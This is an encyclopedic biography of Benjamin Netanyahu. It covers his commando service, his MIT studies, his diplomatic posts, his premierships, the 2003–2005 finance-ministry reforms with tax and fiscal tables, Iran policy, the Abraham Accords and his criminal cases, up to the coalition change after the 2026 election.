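# Benjamin Netanyahu: his career, his premierships and his promotion of Israel as a technology power

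## Education, army service and diplomacy, 1967–1988

Benjamin Netanyahu leads Likud, Israel's main right-wing party, and is the country's longest-serving prime minister. He held the office from June 1996 to July 1999 and from March 2009 to June 2021, and returned to it in December 2022. Likud and its allies lost their parliamentary majority in the election of 27 October 2026. On 6 December he was still caretaker prime minister, with the former army chief Gadi Eisenkot poised to replace him, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026 Live Updates* (2026).

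Israelis vote for parties, and the parties then choose the prime minister (for a few years from 1996 voters chose the prime minister directly). The parliament, the Knesset, has 120 members. No party has ever won the 61 seats needed for a majority, so every government has been a coalition. After an election the president consults the parties and gives one Knesset member the mandate to form a government. Under the Knesset's *Basic-Law* (2001) on the government, that member has 28 days, which the president may extend by up to 14. If that member fails, the president can give a second member 28 days. After that, 61 members can name a candidate for a last try of 14 days, and if this also fails the country votes again. A new government takes office when the Knesset votes confidence in it. The law requires only more votes in favour than against, as the Israel Democracy Institute's *Everything You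 Need to Know About How a Government is Formed* explains, though almost every government has started with at least 61. Removing a sitting government by a no-confidence vote is harder, because 61 members must agree on its replacement. Until a new government wins its vote, the old one carries on as a caretaker. Government formation followed this course in the autumn of 2026. On 7 November Azulay (2026), in *After meeting Netanyahu, Herzog to task Eisenkot with forming government*, reported that Eisenkot would get the mandate the next day, after 67 members had recommended him. Four weeks later Eisenkot told President Isaac Herzog that he had formed a government, but he still had to win the Knesset vote, as Globes' *Eisenkot tells President Herzog he has formed a gov’t* (2026) noted.

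Netanyahu was born in Tel Aviv in 1949 and grew up in Jerusalem, but spent his high school years in Pennsylvania, where his father, Benzion, taught. Benzion was a historian of the Jews of medieval Spain and an activist in Revisionist Zionism, the militant nationalist movement of Ze'ev Jabotinsky, who believed in an "iron wall" between the Jewish state and its Arab neighbours. Benzion worked for Jabotinsky's office in New York in 1940 and then ran the movement's American organisation until 1948.

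### The army, 1967–1972

Netanyahu left school a few days before graduation in June 1967 and returned to Israel to enlist. He wanted to join Sayeret Matkal, the general staff's commando unit, which was then so secret that recruits needed a recommendation from someone in it. Ginsburg, in *Saving Sergeant Netanyahu*, reconstructed these years from interviews with men who served with him. A fellow Jerusalemite recommended him, the commander interviewed him, and in January 1968, after paratroop training, he started in a team of ten. His teammates remembered him as very strong and almost comically upright. After one desert march he at first refused to drink from a full water tank, thinking it was meant for the other team. He was also rather American for a unit that shared the left-wing culture of the kibbutzim, Israel's collective farms. Michael Kovner, a teammate, recalled him going pale when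 he heard the Vietcong called freedom fighters.

In December 1968 the team took part in a raid on Beirut airport, where Israeli soldiers emptied 14 Arab-owned airliners and blew them up. Netanyahu came closest to death the following May, when Israel and Egypt were raiding each other across the Suez Canal. Egyptian troops opened fire on the boats at night, and he went into the water wearing a heavy pack. The captain of his boat reached down and found him by his hair. A second man freed him from the pack but lost hold of him, and a third dragged him out on the Israeli side. One soldier, Chaim Ben-Yona, died. The survivors disagree about many details, including how they got home, but nobody disputes that Netanyahu nearly drowned, not even Kovner, who told Ginsburg that the prime minister "sickens him". Their accounts support what Netanyahu told the United States Congress in 2011, that he had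 almost died in a firefight in the canal.

His best-known operation came at the end of his service. On 8 May 1972 four members of Black September, a Palestinian armed group, hijacked a plane of the Belgian airline Sabena, had it land at Israel's main airport and demanded the release of 315 prisoners. The next day commandos dressed as technicians walked up to the aircraft and burst in through the emergency exits. Ehud Barak, another future prime minister, led them. According to the IDF's own account, *Sabena Flight 571 Hijacking* (2017), the commandos killed the two male hijackers and captured the two women, and one passenger died of her injuries.

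Netanyahu was shot in the arm by a fellow commando, Marco Ashkenazi. *The man who shot Netanyahu laughs it off* (Shindman, 2021) gives both men's accounts. Ashkenazi said that his gun went off as he struggled with one of the women, and that the bullet passed through her and into Netanyahu's biceps. Netanyahu told much the same story at a ceremony in 2012. He added that the woman's wig had come off in his hand, that he had then held her by her hair, and that he had called out to Ashkenazi not to hit her.

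The Prime Minister's Office's *Benjamin Netanyahu Curriculum Vitae* lists a citation for operational command from that year and puts his promotion to captain after the 1973 war, when he was a reservist. Some accounts make him a captain before he left for university. The caption to a photograph of him with his arm in a sling at the reception after the Sabena rescue calls him a lieutenant, so the later date is probably right.

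### MIT, 1972–1976

In September 1972 he enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The fullest account of his time there is *Professor recalls Netanyahu's intense studies in three fields*, which MIT News published in June 1996, just after he was first elected prime minister. It relies largely on what Leon Groisser, an architecture professor who had been Netanyahu's adviser, told reporters that week. The degrees and their dates are on record, but the praise comes from Groisser's memories of a former student who had just become famous.

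Groisser remembered Netanyahu as a young veteran who came to his office and said matter-of-factly that he did not have four years to spend on a first degree. Groisser broke his own policy by letting him take a double course load in his first semester, and let him continue when he coped. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and Netanyahu flew home to serve. He was away for 40 days and caught up on the missed work during the January break. He still finished his bachelor's degree in architecture in February 1975, after two and a half years.

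He then moved to MIT's Sloan School, where he took a master's degree in management in May 1976. By then he had also written about a quarter of a thesis for a second master's, in architecture, taken four courses in political science and won a place on the doctoral programme in that subject. He finished neither the architecture degree nor the doctorate. At one point he told his professors that he wanted to combine architecture and management to relieve Israel's housing shortage. He was already thinking about politics in 1973, when he wrote a paper for a graduate course at Harvard on whether Israel and the Arab states could form a "pluralistic security community".

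At MIT he went by Ben Nitay, a surname his grandfather had used as a pen name. Netanyahu later explained that Americans found it easier to pronounce. Rivals in Israel have used the name to hint that he was not fully committed to the country.

Netanyahu studied architecture and then business at MIT, not computing, despite his later emphasis on technology. His work there that came closest to computing was his management thesis, Nitay and Zurr (1976), *Computerization in the newspaper industry*, which he wrote with Zeev Zurr of Tel Aviv University under the economist Lester Thurow. It runs to nearly 100 pages and deals with how computers would affect a business.

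It is mainly a forecast about newspaper production. Newspapers were then computerising one function at a time. The two authors saw these separate systems becoming more sophisticated and expected them to merge into a single process, breaking up the traditional fixed sequence of production steps. They named three technical advances that would help: data compression, database management and distributed processing (spreading the work over several machines). The forecast was good, and MIT News called it "quite prescient" in 1996.

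The thesis also discussed who would gain and who would lose power, in passages that Blau highlighted in *The Thesis*. Printing unions had drawn their strength from controlling particular steps of production, so a technology that removed those steps threatened their survival. Publishers stood to gain, since data banks would let them gather and spread information about people and issues very quickly, which might increase their political influence. Blau was especially struck by a remark that "anyone with a few million dollars to spare" could now publish a newspaper, because in 2007 Netanyahu's patron Sheldon Adelson founded a free daily that backed him almost without reservation. The parallel is probably no more than an irony, and since the thesis had two authors, nobody can now tell which of them wrote the remark.

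### Entebbe and the Jonathan Institute

On 4 July 1976 Netanyahu's elder brother Yonatan died at Entebbe airport in Uganda. Yonatan, who was 30, commanded the Sayeret Matkal force that rescued about a hundred hostages from a hijacked Air France flight, and he was the only Israeli soldier to die in the raid. Benjamin gave up his doctoral studies after his brother's death.

MIT News dated the start of Netanyahu's political career to the Entebbe raid and said he went straight home in June 1976. The month must be a mistake, since the raid took place in July, and he did not move home that quickly. From 1976 to 1978 he worked in Boston for the Boston Consulting Group, a strategy consultancy, where he became friends with a colleague, Mitt Romney, later a Republican presidential candidate. The consulting job and his Sloan degree made up most of the business background behind his later free-market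 policies.

A series of projects in memory of his brother Yonatan drew Netanyahu into public life. He and his younger brother Iddo edited Yonatan's letters for publication in 1978. That year he also moved back to Israel and took charge of the Jonathan Institute, a private organisation for the study of terrorism named after Yonatan. Netanyahu has said that his hard line on terrorism came from his brother's death. The order of events is consistent with this, though his motive can't be verified. The institute also gave him access to senior politicians. He was 29 and held no political office when it hosted its first international conference in Jerusalem in July 1979. The prime minister, Menachem Begin, gave the opening speech, and the opposition leader, Shimon Peres, attended. The American guests included Senator Henry Jackson and George Bush, who would be vice president within two years.

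The conference's stated aim, according to the notes to Reuters' *Jerusalem* (1979), a newsreel of the opening, was to mobilise public opinion and win over hesitant governments. Netanyahu later edited the proceedings (Netanyahu (1981)) and restated the central argument in an essay, Netanyahu (1986), *Defining Terrorism*. The essay uses the conference's definition of terrorism as the "deliberate and systematic murder, maiming, and menacing of the innocent" to create fear for political ends. This defines terrorism by its victims, so no cause, however just, can excuse it. Netanyahu argued that terrorism had spread across the world because the Soviet bloc and Arab governments supported it. Nuclear weapons had made open war too dangerous, in his view, and terrorism let these governments fight the West by proxy. If so, chasing individual gunmen will never be enough, and the democracies have to punish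 the states that sponsor them.

The conference's closing statement accordingly called for diplomatic and economic sanctions on states that helped terrorists, and for denying terrorists any political status. These demands were immediately useful to Israel. Begin had attacked European governments in his opening speech for letting the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) open offices in their capitals.

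The definition is clear but does not specify who the perpetrator must be, so taken literally it would cover governments that terrorise civilians themselves, whereas the essay treats states mainly as sponsors. The claim about Moscow was weaker. One speaker saw Kremlin involvement in every stage of the Iranian revolution, and some delegates objected to such sweeping statements at the time, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency report *Democratic Governments Urged to Unite to Combat Global Terrorism*. One of them called the event "more an exercise in public relations than anything else". Another complained that it had given terrorists the publicity they depend on.

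Critics have also questioned the institute's independence. Powerbase's *Jonathan Institute, extract from The "Terrorism" Industry* describes it as "a virtual arm of the Israeli state". The source is hostile, but it cites institute officials who told the Los Angeles Times that their funding was private and that the Israeli government was helping to run the 1979 conference. Begin also headed the sponsoring committee, so the conference seems closer to a campaign that included some scholars than to a detached scholarly meeting.

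### Television, Washington and the United Nations

Netanyahu was already arguing Israel's case on American television in 1978, though he spoke only for himself. BuzzFeed News' *28-Year-Old Benjamin Netanyahu On A Local Boston TV Show In 1978* shows him at 28, still calling himself Ben Nitay, arguing on a debate programme that the United States should oppose a Palestinian state. He said the heart of the conflict was the Arab refusal to accept Israel. His evidence was that Arab states had held the West Bank and Gaza for some twenty years and could have set up a Palestinian state there if self-determination had been the real issue.

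In 1982, after two years in management at Rim Industries, a Jerusalem company, Netanyahu went to Washington as deputy chief of mission, the second-ranking post in the embassy. The ambassador, Moshe Arens, had picked him. Israel invaded Lebanon that June and met harsh criticism abroad. When the army called Netanyahu up for reserve duty, he asked to be released so that he could stay in the United States as a spokesman. He made Israel's case to the American media throughout the war and built up the embassy's press operation.

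In September 1984 he became ambassador to the United Nations in New York, a few months after the Jonathan Institute had held a second conference, in Washington. He continued his campaign against terrorism from his new post. In April 1986 he addressed some 400 people at a conference of the Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organisation. He and Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's former national security adviser, agreed there that states that sponsor terrorism cannot expect to escape reprisals, according to JTA's *Israeli Envoy and Former U.S. Official Agree*. A few days later American aircraft bombed Libya.

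It is hard to say how much Netanyahu contributed to this shift in American policy. According to his office, George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, wrote that Netanyahu's advocacy and books had a "decisive influence" on it. The timing alone proves little. McFarlane held the same view and had worked much more closely with the president, so American policy may already have been moving in the direction Netanyahu advocated.

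Netanyahu's office names one concrete achievement at the UN, that he "successfully led the effort" to open its closed archives on Nazi war crimes. This too is his own side's account, and the UN, not any one ambassador, made the decision. But the claim is specific, so it is a better guide to his work there than the same document's statement that he became "renowned" for championing Israel. He left New York in March 1988, returned to Israel and joined Likud in time for that year's election.

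## Likud leader, first premiership and finance minister, 1988–2009

### From deputy minister to party leader, 1988–1993

Soon after joining Likud, Netanyahu came fifth in the party's internal vote for its list of candidates, and he entered the Knesset in November 1988. The foreign minister, Moshe Arens, who had taken him to Washington in 1982, made Netanyahu his deputy. The next foreign minister, David Levy, kept him on, but the two did not cooperate and became lasting rivals.

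During the Gulf War in early 1991, Iraq fired missiles at Israel. Netanyahu, who was already experienced on American television, became Israel's main spokesman on CNN and other foreign channels. Later that year he joined Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir's delegation to the Madrid peace conference, then moved to Shamir's office as a deputy minister.

Likud lost the 1992 election to Yitzhak Rabin's Labor Party, and Shamir announced that he would step down. The party was in debt, and the Supreme Court had ruled its constitution invalid. For the first time, Likud let all of its roughly 216,000 members choose the leader. That probably suited Netanyahu, who was a television figure with only four years in the Knesset. The new electoral law also gave him a good argument, because voters would choose the next prime minister directly and Likud needed someone who could win a personal contest.

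He said little about policy apart from security. He spoke mainly about the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from Syria in 1967, and accused Rabin of secretly planning to give them up. "I'm not talking about the economy, unemployment, or redundancies," he told one rally, ten years before he became finance minister. Benny Begin, a rival candidate and the son of the former prime minister, complained that this was leadership without content.

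In January 1993, during the campaign, Netanyahu admitted on television to an affair and alleged that someone very senior in Likud had threatened to release a compromising video unless he withdrew. Most journalists took him to mean Levy, who denied it. Polls suggested that the confession lost him some support among women and religious voters but may have helped him with the public as a whole. On 24 March he won 52.1% of the vote, above the 40% he needed to avoid a second round. Levy won 26.3% and Begin 15.1%.

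### The election of 1996

From 1993 Rabin's government signed the Oslo Accords with the PLO, which gave the Palestinians limited self-rule in parts of the West Bank and Gaza under a new Palestinian Authority. Netanyahu opposed the accords. In November 1995 an Israeli who also opposed them shot Rabin dead after a rally supporting the accords. Shimon Peres succeeded Rabin and called an early election for 29 May 1996, hoping for a mandate to continue the talks.

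Peres began as the favourite. In January, Israel's security service killed Yahya Ayyash, a military leader of the Islamist movement Hamas, and Hamas retaliated with a series of suicide bombings. Two of them, on 3 and 4 March, killed 32 people, and Peres seemed unable to stop the attacks. The American consultant Arthur Finkelstein ran Netanyahu's campaign. Netanyahu promised a "safe peace" rather than an end to the accords, with further progress depending on the Palestinian Authority fighting terrorism.

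Each voter cast two ballots, one for prime minister and one for a party. Netanyahu beat Peres by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of almost three million. In the party vote, Labor won 34 seats and Netanyahu's list won 32.

The second ballot explains the difference, because right-wing and religious voters could now choose Netanyahu for prime minister and still vote for a smaller party. Shas, an ultra-Orthodox party, went from 6 seats to 10, the National Religious Party from 6 to 9, and a new party of immigrants from the former Soviet Union won 7. Labor and the parties on Netanyahu's list lost 18 seats between them. Netanyahu had also given away places on his list to avoid splitting the right-wing vote. Levy had left Likud in March to found Gesher, which then ran jointly with Likud and took 5 of the list's 32 seats.

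At 46, Netanyahu was Israel's youngest-ever prime minister and the first born in the state of Israel. Direct election made prime ministers bargain more with small parties, though its supporters had hoped it would free them from doing so. His coalition had 66 members and would have lost its majority if Shas, the National Religious Party or the immigrants' party had left.

### First term, 1996–1999

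He therefore depended on partners to his right but was bound by agreements his predecessors had signed. In early September 1996 he met Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian president. Later that month he and Jerusalem's mayor, Ehud Olmert, opened an exit from the Western Wall Tunnel into the Muslim Quarter of the Old City, a step that Peres had put off for the sake of the talks. Palestinians rioted for three days, and dozens of people died on both sides.

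The talks with Arafat survived and in January 1997 produced the Hebron Protocol, under which Israeli troops withdrew from most of that West Bank city. The withdrawal angered the right, when Netanyahu had already alarmed the left with the tunnel.

In the summer of 1997 Hamas bombers killed 21 Israelis in two attacks in Jerusalem. In September Netanyahu authorised the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, to kill Khaled Mashal, a Hamas leader living in Jordan, which had made peace with Israel three years before. Agents posing as Canadian tourists got poison into Mashal's ear on a street in Amman. Jordanian police caught two of them, and others hid in the Israeli embassy while troops surrounded it. King Hussein demanded the antidote and threatened to cancel the peace treaty. Under pressure from President Clinton, Netanyahu supplied it. He also had to free 61 prisoners, among them Sheikh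 Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. The failure was particularly damaging because Netanyahu had built his career on refusing concessions to terrorists.

Suicide attacks stopped for almost a year after Netanyahu's election. Some credited Arafat's arrests of Hamas members. Others thought Hamas had no further reason to attack because Netanyahu had nearly halted the peace process.

In October 1998 he and Arafat signed the Wye River Memorandum, which committed Israel to further withdrawals in the West Bank in return for Palestinian action on security. The Knesset approved it by 75 votes to 19. Some of the 75 must have come from the opposition, because his coalition had never had that many members. He may have secretly considered larger concessions to Syria. In October 2026 the American businessman Ronald Lauder said he had carried messages between Netanyahu and Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad,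 in the late 1990s. By Lauder's account, Netanyahu accepted terms that included leaving the Golan Heights, then refused to sign unless Ariel Sharon, a senior minister, endorsed them. Netanyahu has denied ever agreeing to give up the Golan.

The economic changes of this term attracted less attention. The government began selling its shares in banks and state companies and eased strict controls on foreign exchange. Israelis could now take unlimited money abroad, open foreign bank accounts and invest in other countries. They could also move their savings out if they lost confidence in the government's finances.

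Scandal also hurt Netanyahu. In 1997 the police recommended charging him over the appointment of an attorney general they suspected was meant to go easy on a political ally, but prosecutors found too little evidence for a trial. He still controlled Likud, and in January 1999 he beat Arens, his old patron, for the leadership with 82% of the vote. But at the early election that May, Labor's leader, Ehud Barak, who had commanded the Sabena rescue, defeated him by 56% to 44%, and Likud fell to 19 seats. Levy ran on Barak's list, and Begin led a new party to Likud's right.

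### Out of office and back, 1999–2003

Netanyahu resigned as Likud leader, and Sharon replaced him. For two years he worked as a senior consultant to BATM, an Israeli maker of communications equipment. The police again recommended a trial, this time over $100,000 of free services from a contractor, and the attorney general again declined to prosecute.

Barak's government collapsed in late 2000. The law provided for a new election for prime minister but not for the Knesset, and Netanyahu declined to run unless the Knesset was also up for election, arguing that nobody could govern stably with the existing one. Sharon, who was then less popular than Netanyahu, ran instead and won, and Netanyahu did not become prime minister again for another eight years.

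In September 2002, while a private citizen, Netanyahu told a US congressional committee that Saddam Hussein was moving towards nuclear weapons, and guaranteed that removing Saddam would have "enormous positive reverberations on the region". A US-led coalition invaded Iraq six months later, and inspectors found no active nuclear programme.

Sharon made Netanyahu foreign minister in November 2002 and beat him for the party leadership the same month, by 56% to 40%. After winning the 2003 election, Sharon offered him the Finance Ministry instead. Some commentators thought Sharon wanted to weaken a rival, since the economy was in poor shape and the finance minister would have to make unpopular cuts. Netanyahu accepted on condition that Sharon give him a free hand and back his reforms. In exchange, he agreed to keep quiet about Sharon's handling of security and foreign affairs.

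### The reforms at the Finance Ministry

Israel was coming out of two and a half years of what the Bank of Israel (2006) called severe recession. The Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, had coincided with the collapse of the world technology boom. Output shrank in 2001 and 2002 while public spending kept rising. According to *General Government and How It Is Financed*, a chapter of the central bank's annual report for 2005, the country faced a palpable risk of financial crisis in 2002 and 2003.

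Netanyahu thought an oversized public sector and too much regulation were holding back private business. His first remedy was to hold spending down through the recovery, so that the economy would outgrow the state. Israeli governments had usually spent more as soon as growth brought in more tax, so the state grew in good years and ran into trouble in bad ones. Real spending rose by 0.2% a year in 2003–04 and by 0.5% in 2005, close to the three-year freeze described in popular accounts. The legal ceiling on the deficit was 4% of GDP in 2004 and 3.4% in 2005, not the 1% those accounts give, which may come from a separate limit on spending growth.

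Much of the saving came from cuts to benefits, which were also meant to push people of working age into jobs. Between 2002 and 2005 child allowances fell by 45% in real terms, and unemployment and income-support payments by 37%. The first of these cuts came in 2002, before Netanyahu became finance minister. A programme that required claimants to look for work or train, modelled on one in Wisconsin, began only in 2005, as a pilot. The government had cut old-age pensions by 4% in 2002 and reversed most of that cut in May 2005.

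The government also raised the retirement age. In June 2004 it began moving the compulsory age in the public services from 65 to 67, to keep people working longer and reduce the cost of pensions. But public employees were retiring earlier, because the state also wanted to shrink its workforce and offered them better terms to leave.

A related reform changed how pension funds invested. The government had been selling the funds special non-tradable bonds, about 13 billion new shekels' worth a year in 2001–03. In each of the next two years it sold them less than 4 billion shekels' worth, so the funds had to put the rest of their money into the open market, where private companies could also borrow it.

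Privatisation was meant to increase competition and raise money. The state sold the airline El Al, the shipping company Zim, and shares in banks and in the telephone company Bezeq. Receipts in 2005 came to NIS 8.6 billion, about 1.5% of GDP, and helped cover the deficit without new borrowing.

The last big reform dealt with the banks, which ran most of the country's long-term savings and mutual funds. A bank could lend to a company, invest its customers' savings in the same company and advise those customers on where to save. A committee under Yossi Bachar, the ministry's most senior official, recommended making the banks sell the funds. The aim was to increase competition and reduce conflicts of interest, according to Port2Port's *Bank of Israel 2005 report*. By the end of 2005 the separation had started but was far from finished.

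### What happened to tax rates

Most of the tax reduction that Netanyahu's admirers credit to him did not happen while he was finance minister, and some of it never happened. They often say he cut the top rate of income tax from 64% to 44% and company tax from 36% to 18%.

| | Often-repeated cut | In force in early 2003 | In force in August 2005 | Scheduled for 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top income tax rate | 64% to 44% | 50% | 49% | 44% |
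| Company tax rate | 36% to 18% | 36% | 34% | 25% |

The top rate of income tax was 50% in 2002 (Igdalov, Frish and Zussman, *The Wage Response to a Reduction in Income Tax Rates*, 2017). The figure of 64% probably also includes national insurance and health tax, in which case the popular claim compares three taxes at the start with income tax alone at the end. According to a calculation in the Israeli journal Azure, the three together took 55% of each extra shekel on a typical middle-class salary, and more on higher salaries. The 44% comes from a law that the Knesset passed on 25 July 2005, less than two weeks before Netanyahu resigned, and that took effect the following January (The Jerusalem Post, *Your tax in 06 what can be done*, 2005). The top rate was still 45% in 2010, and by then another law had postponed the 44% rate until 2012 (Harris, *Your taxes new economic efficiency law*,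 2009).

Company tax follows a similar pattern. In April 2004 the government approved a Finance Ministry plan to cut the rate from 36% to 30% over four years, according to International Tax Review's *Israel cuts corporate tax and offers new incentives*. The rate was 34% in 2005, and The Jerusalem Post's *Tax reforms call for serious year-end tax planning* (2005) lists further cuts to reach 25% in 2010. The 18% figure was a target for 2016 in 2009 legislation, when Netanyahu was prime minister again, according to Orbitax's *2009-2010 joint budget; Major economic legislative reform*. The general rate in 2016 was 25%, according to Mondaq's *Israel Tax Highlights 2016* (2016), and is now 23%, according to DLA Piper's *Tax Law in Israel*.

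The income tax cuts also originated before Netanyahu became finance minister. A committee under the accountant Yair Rabinovitch had recommended them, and the Knesset had passed them in 2002. The plan to complete them by 2006 instead of 2008 was announced just before the cuts began in early 2003, so it probably came from his predecessor. Netanyahu included the faster schedule in his recovery plan, which became law that June, and then added further cuts.

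The tax cuts were still substantial, though mostly below the top bracket. The committee had aimed them at people earning between one and a half and five times the average wage. The Bank of Israel's *Tax rates on wages in Israel* (2005) found that the average tax on wages had fallen to the level of other advanced economies by 2005, from considerably above it in 2002. Globes' *Bank of Israel* reported that high earners gained the most over the whole period to 2009.

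Netanyahu argued that lower taxes would encourage people to work. Igdalov and colleagues tested this with the tax files of more than 96,000 employees, comparing people whose marginal rate fell a lot with similar people whose rate hardly changed. They estimated that the cuts of 2003–09 raised total wages in the business sector by about 1.1%. The lowest-paid 60% of employees did not respond, nor did public employees, and the response was strongest in the top tenth. The cuts therefore did little to get people to work more, though they may have encouraged investment, since the study covers only wages.

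### Did the reforms cause the recovery?

The economy recovered strongly. Growth reached 5.2% in 2005, and unemployment fell from 9.8% to 8.8% in the course of that year. The central bank's figures for the public finances, as percentages of GDP, also improved:

| | 2000 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public spending | 50.2 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 49.1 |
| Deficit | 1.3 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
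| Gross public debt | 91.1 | 104.7 | 106.7 | 105.7 | 101.9 |

Public spending in 2005 was at its lowest share of GDP since 1970. Public debt, however, was higher when Netanyahu left office than before the recession. It was still above 100% of GDP, against an average of 68% in developed countries, although some accounts say that he brought it down to one of the lowest levels in the world.

The recovery began in 2003, within months of Netanyahu's arrival at the finance ministry. The retirement age started to rise in 2004, and the banking reform and the largest privatisation receipts came in 2005, so these changes may have kept the recovery going but can't have started it. By the end of his term many commentators were calling the recovery an economic miracle and giving him the credit, which the timing makes hard to accept in full.

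According to *Israel*, the IMF's staff report for 2005, a favourable world economy and better security supported growth that year, along with prudent policies. The intifada was waning, and foreign demand for technology, on which Israel's exports relied heavily, had picked up again. The United States had also agreed to guarantee some of Israel's borrowing, which let the government raise money abroad more cheaply while investors were nervous. By 2005 the government no longer needed to issue new guaranteed bonds, though it was still drawing on deposits that included money from earlier ones.

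Netanyahu's policy could have helped businesses quickly by raising investors' confidence. If investors believed that the government would control its debt, they would lend at lower interest rates. The Bank of Israel counted his fiscal measures among the important reasons why interest rates on government debt fell. It was more cautious about growth, saying only that it could not rule out a contribution from the return of fiscal control.

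Netanyahu's strongest claim to credit is probably his handling of the public finances. Growth alone would have reduced the deficit, but earlier governments had spent the proceeds of growth, and his made the unpopular political choice not to. He seems to have made the recovery safer and perhaps faster, but less violence at home and demand from abroad did more to bring it about.

The poor bore much of the burden. Opponents in Labor, and a few people in Likud, accused him of a Thatcherite attack on the welfare state. The central bank supported the spending limits but agreed with part of the criticism. It found that the measures had increased inequality, at least in the short term, and had badly hurt some people who needed help, because the system couldn't reliably distinguish those who were unable to work from those who chose not to. By 2004 Israel ranked 22nd of 23 developed countries for spending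 on child benefits, after adjusting for its large number of children. Many people who found work stayed poor, and Israel spent less than other developed countries on helping people into jobs.

Netanyahu's defenders can answer that benefits had grown rapidly before 2002 and that in 2005 they were about the same share of GDP as in the mid-1990s. Few people disputed that the deficit required some cuts. According to the National Insurance Institute's *Annual Survey*, the argument was about how deep they should go and why the government was lowering taxes at the same time. The institute, which pays the benefits, put the reductions of 2002–03 at more than NIS 5.5 billion. The tax cuts of 2004 and 2005 cost about NIS 7.5 billion in 2005 alone. The two figures cover different years, but they suggest that the government could have spared the poorest families much of their loss by cutting taxes more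 slowly.

### Resignation and opposition, 2005–2009

Sharon's plan to withdraw Israel's settlers and soldiers from Gaza ended the bargain between the two men. In 2004 Netanyahu threatened to resign unless the government held a referendum on the plan. He voted for it in the Knesset, then immediately gave Sharon 14 days to agree to a referendum. Sharon refused, but Netanyahu stayed. He resigned on 7 August 2005, shortly before the cabinet approved the first phase of the withdrawal by 17 votes to 5. It was too late to stop the withdrawal, but resigning allowed him to face Likud's members as an opponent of it.

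In September he tried to force an early leadership contest against Sharon, but the party refused. Two months later Sharon left Likud to found the centrist party Kadima, and took several ministers with him. Netanyahu won the Likud leadership on 20 December 2005 with less than half of the vote, but well ahead of Silvan Shalom, another former finance minister.

Likud won only 12 seats in the March 2006 election, finishing behind Kadima and Labor. The split explains much of the collapse, though the benefit cuts probably also drove away poorer voters, who had long been among the party's most loyal supporters. Netanyahu remained Likud leader and led the opposition for the next three years. Party members re-elected him in August 2007 with 73% of the vote, and in 2008 he opposed the government's ceasefire with Hamas in Gaza. He became prime minister again in March 2009.

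## Winning, losing and holding the premiership, 2009–2026

### Three coalitions, 2009–2015

Likud came second in the February 2009 election with 27 seats, one fewer than Kadima, now led by Tzipi Livni. But Israel had abolished direct elections for prime minister, and the right-wing and religious parties, including Likud, held 65 seats and all recommended Netanyahu. President Shimon Peres gave him the mandate to form a government, the first time the leader of the second-largest party had received it straight after an election. Netanyahu brought in Labor, which made him less dependent on the parties to his right. His coalition soon had 74 members.

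In 2013 Netanyahu nearly lost control over who joined his coalition. Likud ran on a joint list with Yisrael Beiteinu, the party of Avigdor Lieberman, whose voters were mostly immigrants from the former Soviet Union. Their combined seats fell from 42 to 31, only 20 of which were Likud's. Yair Lapid, a television presenter, won 19 seats with a new centrist party, Yesh Atid. Naftali Bennett, once Netanyahu's chief of staff, won 12 with the religious-nationalist Jewish Home. Lapid and Bennett agreed to enter the government only together and insisted on excluding the ultra-Orthodox parties. Netanyahu accepted their terms and added Livni's new party, which gave the coalition 68 seats. In December 2014 he dismissed Lapid and Livni and called another election.

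The last polls before the vote of March 2015 put Likud behind a centre-left alliance under Isaac Herzog, who is now president. Netanyahu told right-wing voters that he would lose unless they left the smaller parties for Likud. On election day he warned in a video that Arab citizens were voting "in droves", for which he later apologised. Likud won 30 seats to Herzog's 24, and Jewish Home, one of the smaller right-wing parties, fell to 8. Netanyahu brought the ultra-Orthodox parties back into the coalition and left out Lapid. The coalition had 61 of the Knesset's 120 seats until Lieberman joined it a year later.

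Likud never held more than a quarter of the Knesset in these years. Netanyahu stayed in office because he could replace one coalition partner with another, but after 2019 fewer parties were willing to join him.

### Iran and the Abraham Accords

Netanyahu told voters he was the leader who would keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful. At the United Nations in 2012, he held up a cartoon of a bomb and drew a red line near the top to show how much enriched uranium he thought the world should let Iran have. In March 2015, two weeks before Israel's election, he told the United States Congress that the agreement President Obama was negotiating with Iran would lead to a bomb. Republican leaders had invited him without consulting the White House.

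Netanyahu failed to stop the nuclear agreement with Iran, which limited the country's enrichment of uranium in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018, shortly after Netanyahu had presented documents that the Mossad had stolen from a warehouse in Tehran. Netanyahu's supporters considered the withdrawal his greatest diplomatic success. Critics, including former Israeli security chiefs, said it freed Iran to get closer to a weapon. The critics are right about the order of events, since Iran kept to the main limits until 2019 and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Netanyahu answers that the limits would have expired anyway and left Iran with a large, legal programme.

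In September 2020 the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain established relations with Israel under the Abraham Accords, and Morocco and Sudan agreed to do the same within months. In exchange, Netanyahu suspended a plan to annex parts of the West Bank. Palestinian leaders called the accords a betrayal, because the Arab states had promised in 2002 to withhold recognition until Israel accepted a Palestinian state. Netanyahu saw the accords as confirming his long-held view that Israel could make peace with Arab governments without first settling with the Palestinians. They did little for him at the polls, and Likud lost six seats in the election six months later.

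### The criminal cases

In November 2019 the attorney general, Avichai Mandelblit, who had been Netanyahu's cabinet secretary, announced charges against him in three cases.

| Case | What prosecutors allege | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | He took cigars, champagne and other gifts from wealthy businessmen, chiefly the film producer Arnon Milchan, and did favours for Milchan | Fraud and breach of trust |
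| 2000 | He discussed a deal with Arnon Mozes, publisher of the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth: better coverage in return for curbs on the free daily that Sheldon Adelson had founded | Fraud and breach of trust |
| 4000 | He made decisions that benefited Shaul Elovitch, who controlled the telephone company Bezeq, in return for favourable coverage on Elovitch's news site | Bribery, fraud and breach of trust |

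Netanyahu denies all the charges. He says that the gifts came from friends, that favorable coverage is not a bribe, and that the police, prosecutors and press set out to remove a right-wing leader they could not beat in an election. Israeli law lets a prime minister stay in office until a final conviction. His trial, the first of a serving Israeli prime minister, opened in May 2020, and he began testifying in December 2024.

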